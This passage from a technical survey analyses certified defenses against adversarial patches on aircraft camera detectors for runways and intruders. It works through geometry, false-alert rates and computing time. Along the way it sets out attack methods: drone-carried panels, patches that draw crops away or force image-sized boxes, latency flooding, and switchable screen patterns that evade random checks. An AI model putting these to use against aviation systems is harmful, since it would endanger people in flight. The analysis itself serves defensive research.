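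A patch on the ground can appear behind an intruder in the image only when the camera looks down on the intruder. About 80% of the dataset's targets are above the horizon and 19% are below it. Those below are harder to detect even without an attack. The full version of Ghosh and colleagues' system had a recall of 36% for them, compared with 59% for targets above the horizon.

Even then, the sheet would have to be large. Suppose the camera is 300 metres above the ground and the intruder is 1 kilometre away, 5° below the horizon. The ground directly behind the intruder is about 3,400 metres from the camera, so a sheet would need to be 38 metres wide and 107 metres long to match the aircraft's box. A patch carried by a second drone, as Hanfeld and colleagues proposed, could be much smaller. At 50 metres from the camera, a panel 55 centimetres wide and 14 centimetres tall would cover the whole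 intruder in the image.

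## What the proofs can guarantee at approach distances

Nobody has measured certified recall on images of runways or intruder aircraft, but geometry alone rules out many certificates. ObjectSeeker needs a recognisable piece of the object outside a mask that hides the patch, and DetectorGuard needs enough features that the patch cannot affect. The object's apparent size limits the distance at which each condition can hold.

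Unless a source is named, the distances below are calculated for a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, a straight 3° approach and the 1,024-pixel, 60° camera of LARD 2.0. They show where a certificate is impossible, but only testing can show how often certification would succeed elsewhere. The benchmark recalls are a poor guide to that because Xiang and colleagues grouped VOC objects by size in steps of 5% of the image, and the runway, at 1.2% or less, stays in the smallest group throughout the approach.

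### A patch that covers the whole object

If a patch covers the object completely, the attacker can fill it with plain grass or sky. The image is then identical to one with no runway or aircraft, so a detector that reports the hidden object also reports a false one when nothing is there. The detector can avoid this only by inferring the object from its surroundings. Approach lights and taxiways might reveal a runway, but an intruder aircraft in open sky has nothing comparable around it.

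A patch that takes up 1% of the image can cover the entire runway for 98% of the LARD 2.0 approach. An aircraft at 70 metres per second, roughly an airliner's approach speed, flies the remaining 110 metres in 1.6 seconds.

The proofs can guarantee less for intruder aircraft than for runways. A light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan appears wider than a 1% patch only within about 100 metres, in both the LARD 2.0 and the Airborne Object Tracking cameras. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reports flight tests of a camera-only collision-avoidance system for small drones against intruders at closing speeds of up to 144 km/h, or 40 metres per second. At that speed, a 100-metre gap closes in 2.5 seconds.

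No defense can change these distances. But only a patch near the camera, such as a sticker on the windscreen or a panel carried by a drone, is likely to look that large. For a 10-metre board on the runway, the defense is limited instead by its own coarseness.

### The gaps between ObjectSeeker's lines

ObjectSeeker's 30 lines per axis are 34 pixels apart in a 1,024-pixel image. If no line crosses the runway, every half-image shows either all of it or none of it. Any mask that hides a patch on the runway then hides the whole runway, so ObjectSeeker cannot certify the runway against even a single-pixel patch on it. If the runway's position relative to the lines is random, no line crosses it in about 42% of images taken from 6,000 metres and 15% of those from 3,000 metres.

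Dividing the image along one line is enough for a single-pixel patch, because the pixel must lie on one side or the other. But a patch two pixels wide can lie across the line, so that neither half-image is clean. A second line parallel to the first solves this for patches up to 35 pixels wide, because a patch that lies across the first line is then entirely on one side of the second. A second line at right angles to the first would not, because a patch can sit where the two lines cross.

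In general, lines $s$ pixels apart divide the image into strips, and a patch $p$ pixels wide can touch at most

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{p-1}{s} \right\rceil + 1$$

of them. A certificate against a patch anywhere on the object becomes possible, with lucky placement of the lines, when the object's width or height exceeds $(N-1)s$. Once it exceeds $Ns$, some of the object remains visible wherever the lines fall. The table applies this to the runway.

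| Patch width | Possible with lucky placement | Possible wherever the lines fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | At any distance | Within 1,800 m |
| 2 to 35 pixels | Within 1,800 m | Within 590 m |
| 102 pixels (1% patch) | Within 390 m | Within 290 m |

The 10-metre board stays in the middle row throughout the approach because it grows to only 32 pixels. At 1,800 metres, the runway is 34 pixels tall but only 22 wide, so the earliest certificates depend on horizontal lines. The aircraft's exact path makes little difference at the start of the approach, because even the steepest path that LARD 2.0 allows makes the runway only 28 pixels tall at 6,000 metres, which is less than the gap between two lines.

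At the 590-metre point, the camera is about 47 metres above the ground, already below the 60-metre decision height of a standard instrument approach. The aircraft reaches the end of the LARD 2.0 approach about 4.4 seconds later.

Even then, the visible piece may be too small to recognise. At 1,000 metres, the runway is 45 pixels tall, so if two horizontal lines cross it, only about 11 rows lie outside them, at best five or six at each end. At 400 metres, the runway is 100 pixels wide, and at least 16 of its columns stay visible on one side of the board, which is a more plausible basis for a detection.

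With a 1% patch, the larger visible piece of the runway may be only 3 pixels wide even from 280 metres, or about 20 with the best placement of the lines. On a straight approach, this piece contains only one of the runway's lower corners.

For intruders, the lines are 79 pixels apart across the width of an Airborne Object Tracking image. An aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is wider than one gap when it is within about 290 metres, and wider than two gaps within about 145 metres. These distances are almost the same for the LARD 2.0 camera, because the two cameras have similar fields of view and 30 lines divide each one. The shortest detection range that Ghosh and colleagues take from the industry standard is 666 metres, so the default lines would be too coarse when the drone needs to detect the intruder.

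PatchCleanser's masks are even coarser, at 179 pixels wide for a 10-pixel patch. At 1,000 metres, at least one pair of masks hides the entire runway in about 96% of the runway's possible positions.

### How far one pixel reaches

DetectorGuard has no lines, but its receptive fields cause a similar problem. They are 33 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, so a 7-by-16-pixel runway usually falls within 30 of them, arranged in five columns and six rows. One well-placed pixel can affect the features from 25 of these fields, and each of the other five fields covers at most four of the runway's 16 pixel rows.

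The runway would probably go unmarked even without a patch. If each of the 30 features scored 1, like those on the large dog in the earlier example, the highest total at any grid point would be 1,326, well below the VOC threshold of 2,048. The features would need scores of about 1.9 to form a cluster large enough to count. A single corrupted pixel would then cut the highest possible total by about 80%.

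These figures assume that DetectorGuard receives the full 1,024-pixel image. Xiang and Mittal resized images to 416 by 416 pixels in their VOC and COCO tests. The same resizing would shrink the runway to about 3 by 7 pixels, and a one-pixel patch could then affect every feature whose receptive field includes the runway.

The guarantee improves as the runway grows in the image. With the full image and a score of 1 everywhere on the runway's box, a 10-metre board can still erase every mark at 1,000 metres and, barely, at 500 metres. At 280 metres, a solid cluster of marks survives. This calculation favours the defense, because the runway fills only about half of its box at 280 metres and many features would be computed mostly from grass.

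Band voting has the same problem. Of the 19-pixel vertical bands, 25 touch a runway 7 pixels wide, and 19 of those also touch a pixel in its middle column. A certificate against a one-pixel patch requires a lead of more than 38 votes, which 25 bands cannot produce. Even if every band that touches the runway votes for it and all others abstain, the runway must be more than $2p + 18$ pixels wide to be certified against a patch $p$ pixels wide. The runway reaches that width at about 2,000 metres for a one-pixel patch and about 1,000 metres for the 10-metre board. For a 1% patch, it would have to be more than 222 pixels wide, and it never gets that wide on this approach.

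### Patches that do not touch the runway

ObjectSeeker is much more promising when the patch is beside the runway. If the gap between them is at least 34 pixels wide, one of its dividing lines always runs through the gap, so one half-image shows the whole runway without the patch. The benchmark requires three times that gap for a far-patch.

The table gives the ground distances that correspond to 34 pixels. The last column is for a patch lying in front of the threshold, directly under the approach path.

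| Aircraft's distance to threshold (m) | Gap needed beside the runway (m) | Gap needed in front of the threshold (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 230 | 2,460 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 360 |
| 280 | 11 | 73 |

The ground in front of the threshold is harder to control, because a field or roof well outside the airport can appear only a few pixels below the runway. From 6,000 metres, a spot one kilometre short of the threshold appears about 10 pixels below it, and a horizontal line has about a 29% chance of falling between the two.

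In an image taken from 6,000 metres, a board 50 metres to the side of the runway is only 7 pixels from it, and the chance that a vertical line separates the two is about 22%. At 1,300 metres or closer, at least one line always separates them.

As in the VOC tests, the patch's size no longer matters once a line separates it from the object. Size still matters with band voting, because a separate patch can turn every band it touches into a vote for "no runway". The guarantee can therefore hold only if the patch is narrower than the runway.

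It is unknown how often a detector finds the runway when half the picture is black. Bougacha and colleagues chose 1,024-pixel images so that runways would still be recognisable from 6,000 metres, but with the whole scene visible. The missing half may contain taxiways and buildings that help the detector recognise a runway that covers so few pixels.

### Magnification, crops and finer masks

A narrower lens enlarges the runway and the patch by the same factor. This helps with coarse lines and large receptive fields, but not against a patch that already covers the runway, including a sticker on the glass. A 20° lens makes everything 3.3 times as large as a 60° lens, so two lines would always cross the runway from about 4,200 metres out instead of 590.

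But a camera with a narrow lens would often miss the runway. LARD 2.0 allows the aircraft to point up to 24° to either side of the runway's heading until it is 2,500 metres away, and samples that range evenly. The camera therefore points more than 10° off the runway's heading, half the width of the narrow view, in about 58% of those images. A narrow lens would need a mount that turns or several cameras side by side.

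Higher resolution puts more pixels into each piece of the object that ObjectSeeker leaves visible, and it leaves more of DetectorGuard's features unaffected by the patch. It does not move ObjectSeeker's lines closer together relative to the object, because their spacing is a fixed fraction of the image size.

More lines have the opposite effect. To guarantee that two lines cross a runway 16 pixels tall, the spacing must be at most 8 pixels, which takes 127 lines per axis, or 509 runs of the detector including the one on the original image. At 2,000 metres, 63 lines per axis and 253 runs are enough. But at 6,000 metres, the two lines may leave four rows or fewer at one end of the runway. Even with a line at every pixel, which takes 4,093 runs, a patch three pixels wide in the middle of the runway leaves two pieces of about 7 by 7 pixels.

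Using more pixels and more lines together works better. A 4,096-pixel camera with the same 60° lens would show the runway as 27 by 65 pixels from 6,000 metres. With lines 16 pixels apart, a 10-metre board would leave a piece at least 16 rows tall and 27 columns wide. That is larger than the whole runway in a LARD 2.0 image from the same distance. On the full frame, this would take 255 lines per axis and 1,021 runs, each on 16 times as many pixels.

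Cropping can reduce the computation. The runway's position is in a database, so the aircraft can use its estimated position and heading to predict roughly where the runway should appear in the image. A square of 992 pixels in the large image covers about 16° and needs 61 lines per axis, or 245 runs on images about the size of those used today. If the heading is accurate, a position error of 500 metres at a distance of 6,000 metres shifts the runway by less than 5°, so it would still be inside the crop. This looks like the most practical way to get useful certificates early in the approach, but nobody has tested it.

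The proof holds only if the patch cannot influence where the crop is placed. A crop placed by inertial navigation meets that condition, but existing intruder systems place crops around the detector's own initial detections, which a patch can influence. Ghosh and colleagues' system searches the full frame, then takes 512-pixel crops around its four strongest candidates for closer inspection. Kapoor and colleagues use crops about a fifth of the frame's size in the same way. A patch that created four false candidates stronger than the intruder could draw every crop away from it.

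Both systems also use the lower central part of the image to align each frame with the previous one before looking for aircraft. A patch on the ground in that area could disturb the alignment of the whole image, so ObjectSeeker would have to mask both frames before alignment.

Finer masks could meet the geometric condition for an intruder at 666 metres. Its wingspan covers 34 pixels in the Airborne Object Tracking camera, so the lines must be 17 pixels apart. Only vertical lines matter, since the aircraft is about 8 pixels tall, and 143 vertical lines require 287 detector runs. But a patch painted on the fuselage would leave only the wings visible, each less than a pixel thick. The detector would have to recognise an aircraft from one faint line, so certificates against patches on the intruder itself seem infeasible at useful distances.

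Xiang and Mittal suggest using several video frames. This could help against the 10-metre board between 1,800 and 590 metres, where certification may succeed in one frame and fail in the next because the runway moves relative to the lines.

### What is possible at each distance

All entries in the table are calculations. "Possible" means only that the geometry does not rule out a certificate. The DetectorGuard column assumes full-resolution images and a score of 1 for every feature whose receptive field overlaps the object's box. The column for 19-pixel bands assumes that every band touching the object votes for it. The intruder entries use the camera from the Airborne Object Tracking dataset. For these entries, a separate patch must be at least 79 pixels to one side of the intruder.

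| Target and distance | Patch | ObjectSeeker, 30 lines | DetectorGuard | 19-pixel bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, 6,000 m | 10 m board on the runway | No | No | No |
| Runway, 6,000 m | 1% patch over the runway | No | No | No |
| Runway, 6,000 m | At least 34 pixels away | Possible | No | Only if narrower than the runway |
| Runway, 1,000 m | 10 m board on the runway | In about 45% of positions | No | Possible |
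| Runway, 1,000 m | 1% patch over the runway | No | No | No |
| Runway, 1,000 m | At least 34 pixels away | Possible | Possible | Only if narrower than the runway |
| Runway, 500 m | 10 m board on the runway | Possible | No | Possible |
| Runway, 500 m | 1% patch over the runway | No | No | No |
| Runway, 500 m | At least 34 pixels away | Possible | Possible | Only if narrower than the runway |
| Runway, 280 m | 10 m board on the runway | Possible | Possible | Possible |
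| Runway, 280 m | 1% patch over the runway | Possible, but only from a corner | No | No |
| Runway, 280 m | At least 34 pixels away | Possible | Possible | Only if narrower than the runway |
| Intruder, 1,000 m | 1 m patch on the aircraft | No | No | No |
| Intruder, 1,000 m | 1% patch over the aircraft | No | No | No |
| Intruder, 1,000 m | At least 79 pixels away | Possible | No | Only if narrower than the aircraft |

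### An experiment to replace the table

LARD 2.0 already has most of what a measurement would need. It contains about 110,000 images, and Bougacha and colleagues split the airports into a training half and a test half, so no test airport appears in training. They also published their trained YOLO models. The test half has 53,610 labelled runways within the approach limits, and each label gives the camera's position.

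ObjectSeeker needs no retraining, so the experiment could start with one of the published models and 30 lines per axis. The experimenter would run the detector on each test image and its 120 half-images, about 6.7 million runs in total. This would take around 35 hours on one graphics card, based on Xiang and colleagues' timings of about 19 milliseconds per run. The experimenter could reuse these runs for every patch size and position.

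The result could also be more informative than certified recall for one patch size. For each runway, the largest square patch that ObjectSeeker can certify against anywhere in the image is determined by the gap between the smallest left and right half-images that still give passing boxes, or between the smallest top and bottom ones. Given the runway's distance, that size can be converted from pixels to metres for an upright board at the threshold.

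The results should be grouped by distance, with boundaries at 1,800, 590 and 390 metres, where the geometry changes. The dataset takes equal numbers of images from three segments of the approach, the last running from 2,500 to 280 metres. If the labels are spread the same way, about 900 of the test runways are within 390 metres, enough for a usable estimate. For patches beside the runway, results should be reported separately for several gaps between patch and runway, measured in metres, instead of the benchmark's categories of close and far.

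The experiment should also test certification thresholds of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, to show how much of the runway the certificates guarantee the detected box will cover. For landing, *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) requires the box to enclose the whole runway (an IoA of 1), because the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. ObjectSeeker's bound, however, cannot exceed its box-removal threshold $\tau$, which is 0.6 by default.

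Repeating the runs with 127 lines, and with crops around the expected runway, would test the remedies. Using optimised patches to attack the runways that fail certification would show how many are vulnerable and how many the proof method merely cannot certify.

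## The cost in normal detection and computing time

ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image. That is tolerable in an experiment that can take 35 hours, but in flight the runs have to finish before the aircraft has moved far. The defended detector also has to work well on ordinary flights, where nobody has placed a patch. Researchers have measured the added computing time and the effect on normal detection, but only on everyday photographs and street scenes.

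### Detection on clean images

The table gives the clean AP, in percent at an IoU of 0.5, that Xiang and colleagues measured with the YOLOR detector. The last column is the share of clean images on which DetectorGuard raised an alert, with recall fixed at 80% on VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO.

| Benchmark | No defense | ObjectSeeker | ObjectSeeker, ignoring class | DetectorGuard | DetectorGuard false alerts |
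|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 94.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 5.2 |
| COCO | 70.3 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 2.4 |
| KITTI | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 0.2 |

With the Swin detector, ObjectSeeker's losses were slightly smaller, at 1.3, 0.7 and 0.1 points. Both defenses lose little because they normally return the ordinary detector's boxes. *PatchDEMUX*, which takes every answer from a certified classifier, keeps about 94% of the undefended model's AP on COCO. ObjectSeeker keeps almost 99% on COCO, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because PatchDEMUX labels images and ObjectSeeker draws boxes.

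ObjectSeeker never discards a base box, so at the same confidence threshold it finds everything the undefended detector finds. Its losses in normal detection come from extra boxes, which survive the removal step when the detector gives part of an object the wrong class or misjudges how far the object extends behind the mask. Using more lines creates more half-images and therefore more extra boxes, but Xiang and colleagues found that this lowered AP on VOC by less than half a point.

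When DetectorGuard raises an alert on an image, every object in that image counts as missed. Xiang and Mittal attribute false alerts mainly to the classifier mistaking background for an object.

The paper's own figures suggest another cause on VOC. The false-alert rate was 4.0% with YOLOv4 but 0.9% with a simulated detector that finds every object, so most of YOLOv4's false alerts probably came from real objects that the map had marked and YOLOv4 had missed. A landing system could use such an alert, since it may point to a runway that the detector overlooked. On COCO and KITTI, the perfect detector's rates were 1.2% and 1.5%, close to YOLOv4's 1.6% and 1.7%, so background was the main cause there.

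Average precision (AP) can stay almost unchanged even when a defense raises false alerts on clean images. On VOC, DetectorGuard with YOLOR lost only 1.3 points of AP but raised an alert on one clean image in nineteen. AP covers all confidence thresholds, including low ones at which the detector returns enough boxes to cover most of the regions DetectorGuard marks as objects. An operator has to choose one threshold, and a higher one leaves more of those regions without a box, which leads to more false alerts.

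### Why a runway detector may lose more

The runway detector of Bougacha and colleagues does much worse when boxes have to be tight. Its AP is 0.967 at an IoU of 0.5, but 0.697 averaged over the usual range of thresholds. A defense could loosen many boxes without changing the AP at 0.5. ObjectSeeker leaves the base boxes unchanged. But if the detector misses the runway in the full image and finds parts of it in several half-images, the merged box may pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.75. ObjectSeeker's clean results are all at 0.5, so they do not show how often this happens.

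Extra boxes can also lower AP. Bougacha and colleagues trained a second model to detect runways slightly outside the approach limits as well as those inside. On the runways inside the limits, its AP at 0.5 was 0.870, about ten points lower than the first model's. They attribute the drop to boxes around the other runways, which this test counted as errors even though the runways were real.

Distant runways make leftover boxes more likely, because an error of a few pixels is a large share of a small box. Suppose a half-image produces a box of the right size that is shifted sideways. From 6,000 metres, the runway is 7 pixels wide, so a shift of 3 pixels leaves an overlap of 4/7, or 57%. Removing the box requires 60%, so it remains as a second runway. From 280 metres, the runway is 143 pixels wide, and the box would have to shift by 58 pixels to remain. The higher confidence threshold for half-images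 removes only the less confident of these boxes.

A half-image can also hide the runway and leave a taxiway or a straight road as the most runway-like thing in view. If the detector reports it with high confidence, no base box will remove it. If the landing software ignored merged boxes whenever a base box exists, an attacker could supply a false base box and have the real runway ignored. It would be safer to pass every box to the network that marks the corners and let the later shape check reject the bad ones, although that network would then run more often.

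There is some evidence that a more robust runway detector can keep its normal performance, though without a patch certificate. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) limits how much each layer in most of the network can amplify a change in the image. It reports better resistance to attacks on LARD runway images, with clean performance largely preserved. However, these attacks make small changes across the whole image rather than large changes in one patch. One of the illustrated attacks has a total size of 2, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. That is enough to turn only one colour pixel from black to white, which takes 1.7. The design also rules out starting from a pretrained network, whereas ObjectSeeker works with any existing detector.

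### False alerts over a whole approach

Even a low false-alert rate per image can add up over an approach. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft flies the LARD 2.0 approach in 82 seconds, and a camera taking ten images a second would produce about 817 images. On average, DetectorGuard would raise false alerts on 1.6 of them at its KITTI rate, 20 at its COCO rate and 42 at its VOC rate.

If each image were independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alert during an approach would be, at the KITTI rate,

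$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{817} \approx 0.81.$$

To have false alerts on only 1% of approaches, the rate would need to be about one image in 81,000.

Successive images are not independent, however. The aircraft moves only 7 metres between them, so a road that triggers an alert in one image will probably trigger another in the next. This groups the alerts together without changing the average of 1.6 per approach. If they came in runs of 20, about 8% of approaches would have a run, each lasting two seconds. At the extreme, 0.2% of approaches would have alerts from beginning to end and the rest would have none. A navigation filter can easily bridge one missing image, but a long run could leave the aircraft without camera guidance when it needs it.

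None of the three rates comes from approach images. DetectorGuard's classifier works on 33-pixel squares, in which a piece of motorway may look much like a piece of runway. The benchmark threshold is also too high to mark a distant runway, and lowering it would probably cause more false alerts.

### Running time

The first three rows of the table are measurements of ObjectSeeker by Xiang and colleagues on VOC images. The last two rows scale the first two up from ten lines, which need 41 detector runs, to thirty lines, which need 121. The distances assume a speed of 70 metres per second.

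| Lines per axis | Image size (pixels) | Graphics cards | Time per image | Distance flown (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,280 | 1 | 770.6 ms | 54 |
| 10 | 1,280 | 8 | 117.4 ms | 8 |
| 10 | 640 | 8 | about 40 ms | 3 |
| 30 | 1,280 | 1 | about 2.3 s | 160 |
| 30 | 1,280 | 8 | about 0.35 s | 24 |

At 40 milliseconds per image, the defense processes 25 images a second, which is fast enough for most uses. But ten lines are too coarse for a runway. The lines are 94 pixels apart in a 1,024-pixel image, and the runway is wider than that only within about 425 metres of the threshold. A certificate against a patch two or more pixels wide on the runway would therefore be possible only in the last two seconds of the LARD 2.0 approach. From 6,000 metres, a patch beside the runway would have to be about 640 metres from it to guarantee a line between them, compared with 230 metres for 30 lines.

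The finer layouts that suit distant runways take much longer. At about 19 milliseconds per run, the 245 runs for a crop from a 4,096-pixel camera would take 4.6 seconds on one card and 0.7 seconds on eight.

DetectorGuard takes far less computing time than ObjectSeeker. On VOC, Xiang and Mittal measured 54.0 milliseconds for YOLOv4, 48.5 for the map of marks and 0.2 for comparing the two. The total is about 103 milliseconds on one GPU. On two, it is about 54, because the detector and the map can run at the same time. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard certified more objects than ObjectSeeker when the computing budget was less than 20 times that of the undefended detector.

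An aircraft may not have room or power for eight graphics cards. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a small YOLO detector at 66.9 images a second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer. An ensemble of ten detectors processed 5.4 images a second, which is 54 detector runs a second. At that rate, ObjectSeeker would take about 0.8 seconds per 640-by-640-pixel image with ten lines and about 2.2 seconds with thirty.

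Running the detector on only the visible parts of the images would cut the number of pixels it processes by about half, because the two half-images from each line add up to one complete picture. The proof would still hold, since it requires only that the detector receive the same input whenever the patch is hidden. Clean AP and certified recall could change, though, because the detector would receive a cropped picture instead of one with a black area.

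### Why smaller images are a poor saving

On VOC, reducing the images from 1,280 to 640 pixels made ObjectSeeker three times as fast on eight GPUs and hardly affected certified recall. Certified recall fell sharply only at 320 pixels.

But VOC objects are large enough to tolerate downscaling, because most are still about 60 pixels or more across in a 640-pixel image. At 6,000 metres, reducing a LARD 2.0 image from 1,024 pixels to 640 shrinks the runway from 7 by 16 pixels to about 4 by 10, and reducing it to 320 would shrink the runway to 2 by 5.

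In the 640-pixel image, the runway reaches a width of 7 pixels only when the aircraft is about 3,750 metres away, and a height of 16 pixels only at about 3,000 metres. If the detector needs the runway to be as large as it appears at the start of the approach, the smaller image cuts the detection range roughly in half. Intruders also appear smaller. The light aircraft that spans 34 pixels at 666 metres in an Airborne Object Tracking image would span 9 if the image were reduced to a width of 640.

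### Checking only some images

Xiang and Mittal suggest applying their defense to only some video frames, as do Xiang and colleagues for theirs. Checking one image in ten would divide the computing by almost ten. At the KITTI rate, it would also reduce DetectorGuard's average number of false alerts per approach from 1.6 to 0.16.

The guarantee would then cover only the checked images. With one check a second, the aircraft flies 70 metres between checks, and a patch could hide the runway in all nine unchecked images. This may be acceptable during landing, because the runway does not move and the software can use the last certified detection to predict where it should appear next. It is riskier when detecting an intruder, because an intruder can turn. At a closing speed of 40 metres per second, an intruder first visible at 666 metres arrives in about 17 seconds. The 287 runs needed to place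 lines finely enough for its wingspan would take 5.4 seconds on one card at the VOC speed, so there is time for three checks before it arrives.

A printed patch stays in view whether or not the system is checking, but a screen can switch its pattern off. If the checks follow a fixed schedule, the attacker can avoid all of them. If the system processes ten images per second and checks each with a probability of 10%, a pattern shown for one second has a 35% chance of avoiding every check, and one shown for five seconds has about a 0.5% chance. Even when the system checks an image that contains the pattern, the object must still be certifiable in that image.

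### Switching on the defense when something looks wrong

*ARES* (2025) proposes that self-driving cars normally run a fast, unprotected detector and switch to a slow, certified one when they detect an attack. The idea comes from mixed-criticality systems, which are computers that prioritize their most critical tasks when there is not enough time for everything. ARES raised the overall frame rate by up to 8.9 times over its baseline. Its scheduling method for proving that tasks will meet their deadlines also increased the share of randomly generated workloads accepted as feasible by 40.8% to 62.9%.

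Both the reduction in computing time and the guarantee depend on the trigger that switches the car from a fast, undefended detector to the certified one. If a patch can hide the object without setting off the trigger, the certified detector never runs and its proof is irrelevant. The whole system is certified only if, for every permitted patch, either the fast detector still finds the object or the trigger fires.

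A trigger that looks for patches does not meet this condition. Zheng and colleagues measured how much the areas that several defenses flagged overlapped with the real patches. For NAPGuard, the best patch detector in their tests, the overlap was 77% on patches from one standard attack but 11% on GNAP patches, which look more natural. For SAC, it fell from 21% to 0.07%. GNAP patches are also less harmful. Undefended detectors had an AP of 73% for people with GNAP patches and 37% under the standard attack. But an attacker who knows the trigger can look for a patch that is both harmful and hard to recognise, and the adaptive attacks in the same study bypassed several defenses.

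Wu and colleagues' system tracks objects from image to image and turns on an uncertified ensemble of detectors when an object abruptly disappears, so it does not need to recognise the patch. This could catch a patch that comes into view after the detector has found the runway. A patch that hides an intruder from the start would not turn on the ensemble, because the tracker would never have been tracking the intruder.

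For a runway, the system can use the airport database instead and run ObjectSeeker whenever the fast detector reports no runway near the expected position. This rule catches every attack that only removes the runway's box. An attacker could get around it by hiding the runway and creating a false one nearby, for example on a taxiway. A more accurate estimate of the aircraft's position leaves less room for a false runway, but the camera matters most when that estimate is poor.

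DetectorGuard could serve as a certified trigger, since it already guarantees that it will detect part of a certified object or raise an alert. The system would run DetectorGuard on every image and ObjectSeeker only after an alert. If both methods had certified an object, no permitted patch could hide it from the combined system. False alerts would then cost time but would no longer discard boxes. Even at the VOC rate of 5.2%, the average work would be

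$$2 + 0.052 \times 120 \approx 8$$

detector runs per image instead of 121. But DetectorGuard would limit which objects could have a certificate, and it certifies fewer than ObjectSeeker, including no runways at 6,000 metres.

### Attacks on the timing

An attacker can also try to set off the trigger, and a visible patch that does nothing else may be enough. The system then stays in its slow mode. Switching modes therefore reduces average computing but not the peak, and the aircraft still needs enough hardware to run the certified detector on time throughout an attack, unless it can suspend other tasks.

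ObjectSeeker's certificate guarantees the content of the output but not how quickly it is produced. *Can't Slow Me Down* describes latency attacks, which slow a detector by overloading the processing that follows the neural network. If a patch produced 1,000 false boxes in each of 100 half-images, ObjectSeeker would have to compare 100,000 boxes with the base boxes and with each other.

ObjectSeeker could prevent this by limiting the number of boxes it keeps from each half-image. This limit is safe because the half-images that hide the patch give the same boxes with or without an attack. With at most 20 boxes from each of the 120 half-images, the total could not exceed 2,400, and the certification procedure would only have to apply the same limit. A single limit on the boxes from all the half-images together would be unsafe, because if only the most confident were kept, false boxes could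 push out the correct one.

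## What the guarantees leave out: box position, false detections and several patches

The certificate guarantees only that, in one image with one patch, some box with the right label touches the runway, which is not enough for landing or collision avoidance. This limit remains even when the runway is close enough to certify and the aircraft's computer can run the defense in time.

### Where the box is

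With the usual threshold of $T = 0$, a box that covers a single pixel of the runway counts as a detection, and so does a box around the whole image. An attacker can make ObjectSeeker, as well as DetectorGuard, return such a box. In ObjectSeeker, the patch makes the ordinary detector return one image-sized "runway" box for the original image. That base box covers every masked box, so the removal step deletes them all, including the accurate ones from half-images that hide the patch. ObjectSeeker then returns only the image-sized box, and the certificate is still valid.

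Discarding impossibly large boxes before the removal step would block this attack, and the proof would still hold if the certification procedure applied the same limit. But the attacker could still use the largest box allowed, and the merging step would also need a limit.

For collision avoidance, an image-sized "aircraft" box is a warning that something is ahead, but it doesn't show which way to turn, because the aircraft could be anywhere in the Airborne Object Tracking camera's 68° view. Software that judged distance from the box's width would place an aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan about 8 metres away. Xiang and colleagues suggest that $T = 0$ may be good enough for counting objects or recognising traffic signs, but that a robot moving among large obstacles may need a higher value.

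Landing is more demanding because the software crops the image to the box before it looks for the corners. The crop has to contain the whole runway but also be small, since resizing a large crop makes the corners' positions less precise. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* reports that a YOLOv5 detector had an AP of 96.9% by the usual measure, but 0.8% when a box also had to enclose the entire runway. Enlarging the boxes by about nine pixels per side on average raised the stricter AP to 56.9%.

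The method sets that margin from the detector's errors on a set of calibration images. It guarantees that the enlarged box will contain the runway at least 70% of the time, but only if the images in flight resemble the calibration images. An attacker who can choose the box breaks that assumption, and a nine-pixel margin helps little when the box touches only one end of a runway 143 pixels wide.

Even a perfect box doesn't protect the network that finds the corners, because a patch on the runway will be inside the crop. The consistency check of Valentin and colleagues can catch some of the resulting errors. In one of their examples, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and no plausible aircraft position fitted all the corners. The check is possible because four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the camera's position and orientation.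 But a patch that moved all four corners to match one false position would pass.

### Certificates for more of the object

Raising $T$ rules out boxes that barely touch the object. Averaged over different values of $T$, ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC with YOLOR was 34.5% for far-patches, 25.7% for close-patches and 4.35% for over-patches. At $T = 0$, the figures were 58.9%, 46.7% and 18.0%.

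Much of the drop comes from the proof's 60% ceiling, so every threshold from 0.6 upwards adds zero to the average. If certified recall stayed constant up to 0.6 and then fell to zero, the averages would be about 35%, 28% and 11%. The far-patch result is therefore almost as good as the method allows, while the over-patch result is less than half its limit.

In the over-patch case, a 10-metre board in the middle of the runway's 143-pixel-wide box, seen from 280 metres, leaves at most 39% of the box visible on each side. If the detector's box stops at the mask, the certificate can cover at most 23% of the runway (0.6 × 39%), even if the dividing lines are exactly at the board's edges.

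No value of $T$ excludes the image-sized box, however, because its IoA is always 1. Xiang and colleagues therefore built a second version of ObjectSeeker that guarantees a minimum IoU. In this version, masked boxes more than 5% of the image's width or height away from the mask probably show the whole object, so a base box can remove one only if the two have an IoU above 0.8. Among those that remain, the most confident box replaces any others whose IoU with it is above 0.8. The original rules still apply to masked boxes nearer the mask.

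Let $A$ be the part of the true box that the masked box misses, $B$ the part they share, and $C$ the part of the masked box outside the true box, all measured as areas. Whatever box finally replaces the masked box, its IoU with the true box is more than

$$\frac{\tau B - (1-\tau)\,C}{A+B+C}, \qquad \tau = 0.8.$$

If the true runway box is 100 by 40 pixels and a masked box of the same size is shifted 10 pixels to the right, then $A$ and $C$ are 400, $B$ is 3,600, and the bound is 2,800/4,400, or 0.64. With a shift of 20 pixels, the masked box still has an IoU of 0.67 with the runway box, but the bound is exactly 0.5, so the box just fails a certification threshold of 0.5.

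At that threshold, the YOLOR version certified 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO against far-patches. The Swin version certified 34.9% and 28.6%. On VOC, Swin led YOLOR by 9 points when any overlap was enough, so the best detector for one guarantee may be a poor choice for the other. With YOLOR, clean AP was only 0.1 points below standard ObjectSeeker's on both benchmarks.

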